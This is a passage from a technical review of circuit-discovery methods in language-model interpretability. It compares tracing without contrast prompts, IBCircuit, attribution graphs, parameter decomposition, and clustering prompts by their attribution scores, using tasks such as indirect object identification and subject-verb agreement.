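One trace used the prompt "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Five MLPs and an attention head wrote a signal at "Justin" that was labeled "proper noun". The word "to" carried a matching signal, and the match made two name movers, 9.9 and 10.0, attend more to "Justin". A comparison with an ABC prompt would probably miss this step, because an ABC prompt has proper nouns in the same places and the signals would cancel. But the trace does not show that the step is specific to IOI, and the model might use it in any sentence where a name should come next.

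### Different circuits for different sentences

Franco and colleagues traced a circuit for each of 3,000 IOI prompts, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders, and grouped the circuits by how many connections they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits divided according to whether the indirect object came first or second in the opening pair, and the wording made little difference. Wang and colleagues had suspected that the model used slightly different circuits for different templates, and that averaging hid the differences.

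Name mover 9.9 was active in both groups but received different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads wrote a signal labeled "second item in a parallel pair" at "Kelly". Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attended to "Kelly". When the indirect object came first, head 9.9 relied instead on signals with vaguer labels related to parallel or repeated structure. This fits Kissane and colleagues' earlier finding that GPT-2 small tracks whether a name came before or after "and".

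Tracing required no prompt pairs, but the researchers made the discovery by comparing traces. They had built the dataset to vary the order of the names and the wording, so they could label the groups by these properties. Different properties mattered in the other two models. The table also shows how many signals received a label that passed a statistical test.

| Model | What the circuits varied with | Signals whose label passed |
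|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Order of the two names | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | Wording | 50% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Neither, consistently | 31% |

In Pythia, one difference had an understandable cause. Prompts about people "commuting to the" station contain an extra "to". The representative circuit for these prompts used head 4.5 at the repeated "to" as well as at the repeated name, apparently to mark which "to" introduces the recipient. Nobody had designed the two wordings to test this. In Gemma, neither property the researchers had varied explained the differences, so they had no good name for what distinguished the traces.

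Language models wrote the labels after the tracing was complete. For each signal, one model read the 40 passages where the signal was strongest and wrote a short description. Another model then judged whether the description fitted 20 of those passages and 20 random ones. The judge's median accuracy was 70% for GPT-2 small, 65% for Pythia and 60% for Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. A label passes if the judge accepts it significantly more often for the strong passages than for the random ones. Passing is weak evidence that the label is the best description.

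The label "second item in a parallel pair" deserves similar caution. The passages where head 8.6's signal is strongest include computer code in which "y" follows "x" and a pair of proteins whose names end in 1 and 2. "Second item" is a reasonable summary of these, but applying it to Jack and Kelly is a hypothesis about what the signal does in a very different kind of text. A researcher could test it with a new pair of sentences that differ only in which name is second.

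Attention is also only part of the computation. When a signal comes from an MLP, ACC++ records the MLP as the source but does not trace what caused the MLP to produce it.

### Learning where noise does no harm

Bian and colleagues avoid corrupted prompts by adding noise inside the model and learning how much each component can tolerate. Their method, IBCircuit, gives every component a gate λ between 0 and 1. If h is the component's normal activation, the rest of the model receives

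$$\hat{h} = \lambda h + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon$$

where ε is random noise with the same mean μ and variance σ² as the component's activations over a batch of prompts. A gate of 1 leaves the activation alone, and a gate of 0 replaces it with noise.

Training adjusts all the gates together to minimise

$$D_{KL}(\text{full model} \,\|\, \text{noisy model}) + \beta \times \text{information kept}$$

The first term keeps the output close to that of the intact model, and the second makes open gates expensive. The constant β sets the balance between them. In the paper's derivation, the cost of keeping information in one component is

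$$-\ln(1-\lambda) + \frac{(1-\lambda)^2 - 1}{2} + \frac{\lambda^2 (h-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For an activation one standard deviation from its mean, the penalty is about 0.02 for a gate of 0.1, 0.44 for a gate of 0.5 and 2.21 for a gate of 0.9. A gate therefore stays open only if closing it would noticeably change the output. The circuit consists of the components with the highest gates, and the user decides how many to keep.

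In GPT-2 small, IBCircuit recovered the published IOI heads better than ACDC and two other methods. On the greater-than task, it was worse than ACDC at recovering the published heads, and its smallest circuits were less faithful. Bian and colleagues suggest this task is harder to learn because it has many correct answers. The test may also favour ACDC, since the published circuit, ACDC's search and the faithfulness test all used 01 prompts. However, when the methods selected individual connections rather than heads, IBCircuit's circuits were more faithful than ACDC's on both tasks, so any bias can't be very strong.

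IBCircuit does not require anyone to write corrupted prompts, but it still trains on a dataset for a single task. Its noise has the mean and variance of the activations in that dataset, so it can preserve whatever all the prompts share, just as mean ablation over IOI prompts can preserve the repetition of a name.

Mixing templates could reduce this problem, which may be why IBCircuit recovered the IOI heads so well. But the user still has to collect prompts that show the same behaviour.

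Bian and colleagues don't need corrupted prompts for training, but they do use them to show that the resulting circuits are good. To measure how well a circuit works alone, they replace everything outside it with activations from prompts with other names or, for the greater-than task, years ending in 01.

### Graphs of features and neurons

Heads and MLPs are large parts that can do several jobs at once. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace smaller units through a modified copy of the model. *Circuit Tracing* calls this copy a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLPs. The transcoder is a network trained to imitate them using features, only a few of which are active at a time.

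The open-source library *circuit-tracer* takes a prompt and a model that already has trained transcoders. It produces a graph of the direct effect of every active feature and input token on the other features and on the output logits. The graph also contains error nodes, which stand for what the transcoders fail to reproduce. A large effect from an error node means that part of the explanation is missing. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as only partially revealing the model's steps.

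Building such a graph doesn't require a contrast pair. The transcoder learns its features without anyone naming a concept, and people interpret and annotate the graph afterwards. They can then test an interpretation by changing a feature's value and checking whether the output changes as expected. However, a graph can show a concept only if the transcoder has learned something that corresponds to it during training.

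Arora and colleagues do without a transcoder and trace the model's own MLP neurons. If v is a neuron's activation on the prompt and m is the quantity to explain, the neuron's score is

$$\text{score} = v \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

The gradient is calculated in a version of the model where attention weights and some other nonlinear parts stay fixed. It is then multiplied by the neuron's activation, measured as a difference from zero, whereas a pair of prompts would allow using the difference between the neuron's two activations.

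In their main example, they asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a question Anthropic had also studied. For m they used the sum of the five highest logits, so they did not have to specify "Austin" or a wrong alternative. The search returned 257 neurons, each responsible for at least 0.5% of m. Using descriptions of the neurons that a language model had already written, they picked 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

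The groups match those Anthropic had found in a different model. Arora and colleagues call this striking, but they knew the earlier result when they made their selection, which left out more than 200 neurons. Intervening on the groups gives better evidence. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of another state, and changing any other group except "state" also changed the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

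The paper also tests tracing without pairs on subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". The search used only the original sentences, and circuits of MLP neurons still needed far fewer units than circuits of other model components. But the metric was still the logit difference between the singular and plural verbs, so the experiment kept the second prompt's answer even though the search no longer used the prompt itself. That answer specifies number as the property of interest, much as choosing "John" as the wrong answer does for IOI.

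### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition starts from the model's weights instead of from a prompt or a task. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple matrices, which it calls subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent measures how strongly its input points along one direction, V_c, and writes a corresponding amount along another, U_c. Training optimizes the subcomponents so that only a few matter on any given input. It also produces a way to estimate how much each one matters, which is called its causal importance. A subcomponent is unimportant on an input if ablating it there would have little effect on the output.

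Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. In a toy model that continues repeated patterns, the adapted method recovered the two-step circuit they expected. In GPT-2 small, they found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposed all 24 weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition had room for 38,912 subcomponents, but only about 10,000 were important enough to count as active. An average of 205 mattered at each position in the text.

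The method takes the trained model and a large sample of text as input, so nobody has to choose a behaviour, a contrast or an answer. This makes it attractive for models whose concepts people do not know. But a subcomponent that is important only in situations missing from the sample will look unimportant.

The output is also much less specific than a circuit for a task. The 205 subcomponents at a position include everything the model needs there, so finding those that matter for one behaviour raises the problem of the generic heads again. Larger mechanisms may involve several subcomponents, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* proposes combining those that tend to be active together. Only afterwards does someone assign labels such as "golf", by reading the passages on which a subcomponent matters and deciding what they have in common.

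## Letting the model's own computation group the prompts

Most of the methods so far, including those that need no corrupted prompt, start with clean prompts that someone chose as examples of one behaviour. Wang and colleagues, for instance, pooled 15 IOI templates that a person would solve the same way. If the model solves some of them differently, averaging over the pool mixes several mechanisms into one circuit. A few research groups have therefore tried to sort prompts by what happens inside the model.

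### Starting from ordinary text

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, object that earlier methods for studying the finer parts of a model make researchers "begin with the answer", because they need curated data that isolate the behaviour. Their own pipeline for Pythia-70M, a small open model, starts from a text corpus:

1. Take many passages, each ending just before a word that the model has to predict.
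2. Describe each passage by the model's activations on it, by gradients, or by both, and group similar passages. This step adapts a method that Michaud and colleagues published in 2023. Two passages have similar gradients when small changes to the same internal parts would improve the prediction on both.
3. For each group, estimate how the prediction would change if each sparse autoencoder feature were zero. The features and connections with the largest effects form the circuit.

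Let m measure how well the model predicts the next word. The simplest estimate of a feature's effect on m, used in attribution patching, is the gradient of m at the feature's normal value times the change in the feature. This fails when the feature is already so strong that small changes to it don't affect m. Suppose m increases by the same amount as the feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat, and the feature's normal value is 2. Setting the feature to zero lowers m by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero. Marks and colleagues instead average the gradient over ten evenly spaced values of the feature, starting at zero and moving toward its normal value. Half of those values are below 1, where the gradient is 1, so the average gradient is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × (0 − 2) = −1, which matches the actual change in m.

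The pipeline produced thousands of circuits without any prompt pairs. In one group of passages, the next word continues a rising series of numbers. Its circuit combines a feature that copies the last number from an earlier, similar place in the text with one that moves on to the next number. In another group, the next word is "to". One feature in its circuit responds to words that often take an infinitive, as in "wanted to", and another responds to the object of a verb or preposition.

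Both groups mix mechanisms, but only the "to" group is a problem for the idea of one circuit per group. The two number features work in sequence, so the model needs both for the same prediction. The two "to" features look like alternatives, and a given passage may use only one. Marks and colleagues describe evaluating these groups and circuits as an open problem.

Another of their experiments tests more directly whether a person can supply the concept afterwards. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender predicted profession perfectly. A person then looked at the features in the classifier's circuit and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the share of outputs that matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. Nobody had to write pairs that differed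 in gender or suspect gender in advance, but the person did need to know what the classifier was supposed to use and to recognise gender in the features.

### Two tasks in one circuit

Hand-assembled datasets can also mix mechanisms, and the usual test of a circuit may not reveal it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) showed this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* by deliberately mixing tasks, including two-number addition and entity binding, where the model reads which object is in which lettered box and then has to name the object in one of them. They used a gradient-based approximation of patching, averaged each edge's score over 600 prompts, and kept the top 5% of edges. The table gives the faithfulness of the resulting circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

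| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit from the mixture works on both tasks, although neither single-task circuit works on the other task. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The search had combined two mechanisms into one circuit, and a researcher who saw only the high scores would have no reason to suspect it.

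This happens because the search averages each edge's score over all the prompts. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 on every addition prompt and 0 on every entity-binding prompt, another edge does the reverse, and thousands of unimportant edges score 0.05 on everything. In an equal mixture, the two important edges average 0.4 and the search keeps both. If addition makes up only 5% of the prompts, the addition edge averages 0.04 and ranks below the unimportant ones. A pooled dataset can therefore merge two common mechanisms and lose a rare one. In GPT-2 small, Rai and colleagues mixed IOI with a task about repeating a pattern of names. Once IOI prompts made up 30% of the data, the circuit's IOI score reached 88% of the score of a circuit found on IOI alone.

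Searching the same half-and-half dataset does not always produce a circuit that mixes the two tasks. With a cruder approximation of patching, the search found a circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition alone.

### Variants of a single task

Rai and colleagues then asked whether prompts for one task can also need different circuits. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, the number of items, the position of the answer or the kind of name. For two variants i and j, they found a circuit on each and calculated how much worse i's circuit does on j's prompts than j's own circuit:

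$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

Here f is faithfulness, C is a circuit, and D is a set of test prompts. A transfer fails if this shortfall is larger than the variation expected from drawing new test prompts. The table counts the results for 136 pairs of variants in three models.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
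| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeating a pattern | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions, but 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, so the total mostly reflects that task. The failures also vary widely in size. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first of eight boxes scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, where a dedicated circuit scores 0.93. The circuit for the eighth box also counts as failing on the fourth, although it scores 0.92 there and the dedicated circuit scores 0.98.

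For most pairs, the overlap between circuits adds little evidence that the mechanisms differ. Repeating the search on separate halves of the same variant gives two circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.58. The median index is 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.45 for pairs that transfer neither way. Only the last figure is far below 0.58.

The seven pairs that fail in both directions are the best evidence of different mechanisms. Three of them come from replacing names with "Person X" and "Person Y" in IOI, which fails in every model. A fourth compares IOI prompts about three people with prompts about Mary and John that also mention Mary talking on the phone before John gives the drink. The answer is still "Mary", but both names now occur twice, so the rule that originally defined IOI, to output the name that occurs once, gives no answer. A person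 might well put both variants in one task without noticing that the phone prompts rule out this algorithm.

### Sorting prompts by their attribution scores

To avoid relying on task names, Rai and colleagues add a step before the search for a circuit:

1. Calculate a score for every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, and record only whether each edge is in the set.
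3. Compress these long lists of zeros and ones to 20 numbers per prompt.
4. Divide the prompts into groups whose numbers are similar, with a standard clustering algorithm.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

On mixtures of up to four tasks, every group in all three models contained prompts from only one task, although the algorithm had no task labels. Each group's circuit worked on its own task and, with few exceptions, hardly at all on the others. When Rai and colleagues divided the prompts at random instead, each circuit worked on several tasks, like the circuit from the deliberate mixture. However, GPT-2 small's prompts formed seven groups, although they came from two tasks. Two of those groups contained IOI prompts with letters instead of names, but only one of their circuits did best on such prompts, so the model may not use a different mechanism for each group.

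Within a single task, the results were weaker. For the seven pairs that fail in both directions, the algorithm put 87 to 100% of the prompts into groups dominated by one variant, compared with about 50% for random groups. In four of these pairs, the resulting circuits each covered a different variant, and a fifth pair showed this pattern more weakly. Random groups produced the pattern for two pairs. For the other 129 pairs, grouping by attribution did not consistently separate the circuits better than chance.

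This method still needs a corrupted prompt for every clean one, because the edge scores measure what changes between the two. Rai and colleagues generated the corrupted prompts with a different rule for each task. For IOI they usually replaced the second mention of the subject, for entity binding the letter of the box in the question, and for addition the whole sum. Applying these rules requires knowing each prompt's task, so the scores still depend on the task labels. Prompts from two tasks might fall into separate groups partly because the rules changed different things.

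The same worry applies within IOI. The prompts about three people formed their own group in every model, but corrupting them replaced two names, rather than one as in the other variants. Repeating the analysis with scores that need no second prompt, like those of Marks and colleagues, would show how much the grouping depends on the corruption rules.

### Templates that change what the model has to do

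In subject-verb agreement, wording alone can have a large effect on the circuit. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement prompts written in many templates. The templates fell into two groups that shared almost no circuit edges with each other, although circuits within each group overlapped substantially. Circuits also varied with the template for IOI and in Pythia-160M.

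The templates suggest one possible reason. In some, such as "The books", the noun that determines the verb's form comes directly before it, so the information is already where the model makes its prediction. In others, such as "The book on the table", attention heads have to carry it past other words. Marks and colleagues found a similar division in Pythia-70M. Their circuit for agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") had a lot in common with the one for agreement across a phrase ("The secretaries near the cars"), and less with the circuits for sentences where the subject is next to the verb.

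If distance explains the two groups, the longer sentences involve an extra task, so the model isn't using two arbitrary methods for the same task. The corrupted prompts differ in the same way, since each template changes the noun that controls the verb, wherever it stands. "Subject-verb agreement" would then be a poor guide to which prompts to average, even though it is a good linguistic description of what the sentences have in common.

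Wu and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach because people can express the task in endless ways, and that changing a circuit found on some templates may have unexpected effects on others. In one case, they patched a prompt using a circuit found on another prompt. This should have encouraged plural verbs, but the model favoured singular ones.

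They also looked at models trained to have few non-zero weights, which might have forced different templates to share a circuit. The circuits for different templates did overlap more as the weights became sparser, but so did the circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore mean only that each component served more functions.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. In principle, the model's computation would then determine how prompts are grouped. But someone must still decide how much overlap counts as "the same", and even repeated searches on one kind of prompt do not return identical edges.

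### Different edges, same computation

The copying experiments of Bayat Makou and colleagues, in which the template and the corruption rule stayed fixed and only the frequency of the words varied, are the strongest warning against treating low overlap as a different mechanism. One of their tests concerned edges that appeared in the circuit for only one frequency condition, such as rare words. The researchers took the core of edges that all five conditions shared and added the edges specific to one condition. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that condition's prompts with the average gain on the others:

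$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on other conditions}}{\text{gain on the same condition}}$$

If the edges did something special for rare words, this ratio would be low. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4B, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, a ratio of 0.97. The lowest ratio in any of the five models was 0.81. By contrast, in the small transformers trained to follow two different rules, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, with a ratio of −0.06. About 90% of the frequency-specific edges appeared in only one of three repeated searches, so the search probably picked most of them by chance.

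Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped activations between prompts with rare and common words. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and matching the two prompts on word frequency made almost no difference. In a smaller study of subject-verb agreement, edges specific to one condition also helped other conditions nearly as much as their own, with ratios of 0.94 to 0.99 for words of matched length.

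These results are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues. Replacing common words with rare ones leaves the copying procedure unchanged, whereas moving the answer to another position or repeating a different name may require a different procedure. But the results do make some of Rai and colleagues' evidence look weaker. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on less common words were 92.1% accurate on common ones, while circuits found on common words were only 71.7% accurate on less common ones. A transfer test might well count this as a one-way failure, although the other tests suggest a single mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger circuits for less common words. Rai and colleagues kept circuit size constant, so that explanation doesn't directly apply to their results, but it is still a reason not to treat their 86 one-way results as 86 cases of different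 mechanisms.

No fixed level of overlap would separate the two situations either. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different frequency conditions had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, lower than the 0.45 for the pairs that failed both ways in the other study. The studies used different models, search methods and circuit sizes, all of which affect the index. Testing each circuit on the other group's prompts is more informative than comparing lists of edges.

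### Grouping the answers to one prompt

The same idea can apply to a single prompt, since a model may reach different answers in different ways. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) sampled 500 answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 300 ambiguous questions and grouped the answers. The researcher supplies the question but does not have to choose a right or wrong answer.

They describe each answer with two vectors. The first represents the answer's meaning and comes from a separate language model. The second records how much each feature active on the question contributed to the answer. As in Arora and colleagues' tracing of neurons, each contribution is an activation multiplied by a gradient, so this step needs no second prompt. The gradient is taken of a token's logit minus the average logit over the whole vocabulary, with the average replacing the logit of a named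 wrong answer. They then average the contributions over the answer's tokens.

The grouping minimises

$$H + \beta\,\big[\gamma D_{\text{meaning}} + (1-\gamma) D_{\text{attribution}}\big]$$

The two D terms measure how far the answers lie from the centre of their group in meaning and in attribution. H is the entropy of the group sizes, which penalises extra groups. It is 0 for one group, 0.69 for two equal groups and 2.20 for nine equal groups. The algorithm splits a group when the answers within the new groups are similar enough to outweigh the increase in H. A larger β therefore gives more groups, and γ sets the relative importance of meaning.

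One question asked who sang "If god was one of us?". Qwen3-8B named many different artists, but the first three groups mainly reflected the style of the answer. One group contained formatted answers about a solo artist, another contained long descriptions of a band, and the third contained answers with little formatting. As β rose from 0.5 to 1.0, these split into nine groups, some of which separated bands from solo singers. A researcher studying how the model recalls a singer would probably have written a pair of questions about two songs, and so missed that the model's answers differed mainly in style.

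Cho and colleagues subtracted the average of all the groups' attribution vectors from each group's vector to find what distinguished that group. Features that contributed equally to every answer cancelled out, much as generic heads did when Ferrando and Voita subtracted one set of traces from another. But Cho and colleagues used the model's other answers to the same question as the comparison, so they did not have to find or write a contrast set.

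Intervening on the features gave some evidence that the groups reflect causes. For each group, Cho and colleagues took the most typical answer, picked the five or ten features that contributed most to it, and weakened or strengthened them. The correlation between the strength of the intervention and the change in the model's preference for that group's answers was between 0.20 and 0.39, depending on the settings. It was between 0.10 and 0.23 when they picked features from a random answer in the same group, and around zero for groups based only on meaning. The joint grouping picks out better features than either alternative, but the modest correlations mean these features give only limited control over which kind of answer the model prefers.

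### The choices that remain

People still choose the text, and a method that sorts passages can find only behaviours that occur in them. Common behaviours will also have more influence on the groups. Marks and colleagues come closest to leaving the choice of behaviours open, by using a general corpus. Rai and colleagues drew their mixtures from four well-studied tasks, and they could judge the groups only because they knew which variant each prompt came from. A researcher with an unlabelled corpus could not check the groups this way.

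The measure of similarity can also change which prompts belong together. Suppose three prompts have these scores on three edges:

| Prompt | Edge 1 | Edge 2 | Edge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Rai and colleagues' procedure records only which edges account for 99% of the total, so it treats A and B as identical. Cosine similarity, which also depends on the sizes of the scores, is 0.99 for A and C but only 0.22 for A and B, so it would group A with C instead. Rai and colleagues preferred the first kind of measure because it separated the groups more clearly in their data. But clear separation doesn't prove that the groups match the model's mechanisms, since prompts could separate just as clearly by vocabulary.

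The number of groups also depends on the researcher's choices. On the mixture of tasks in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a statistical rule for choosing the number gave between 7 and 13 groups, depending on how Rai and colleagues compressed and clustered the scores. On mixtures of variants from one task, the rule produced too many groups, so they set the number of groups to the number of variants they had included. The results for those mixtures therefore depend on knowledge that a researcher exploring an unfamiliar behaviour would lack. Cho and colleagues' algorithm determines the number of groups, but someone must first set β.

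In all three methods, researchers label the groups last. In Rai and colleagues' method, working out what a group represents requires reading its prompts or interpreting its circuit. They leave open what to do with groups that have no description a person can understand, and how to assign a new prompt to a group. Solving the second problem would make an unnamed group more useful, because researchers could test its circuit on new prompts before knowing what those prompts had in common.
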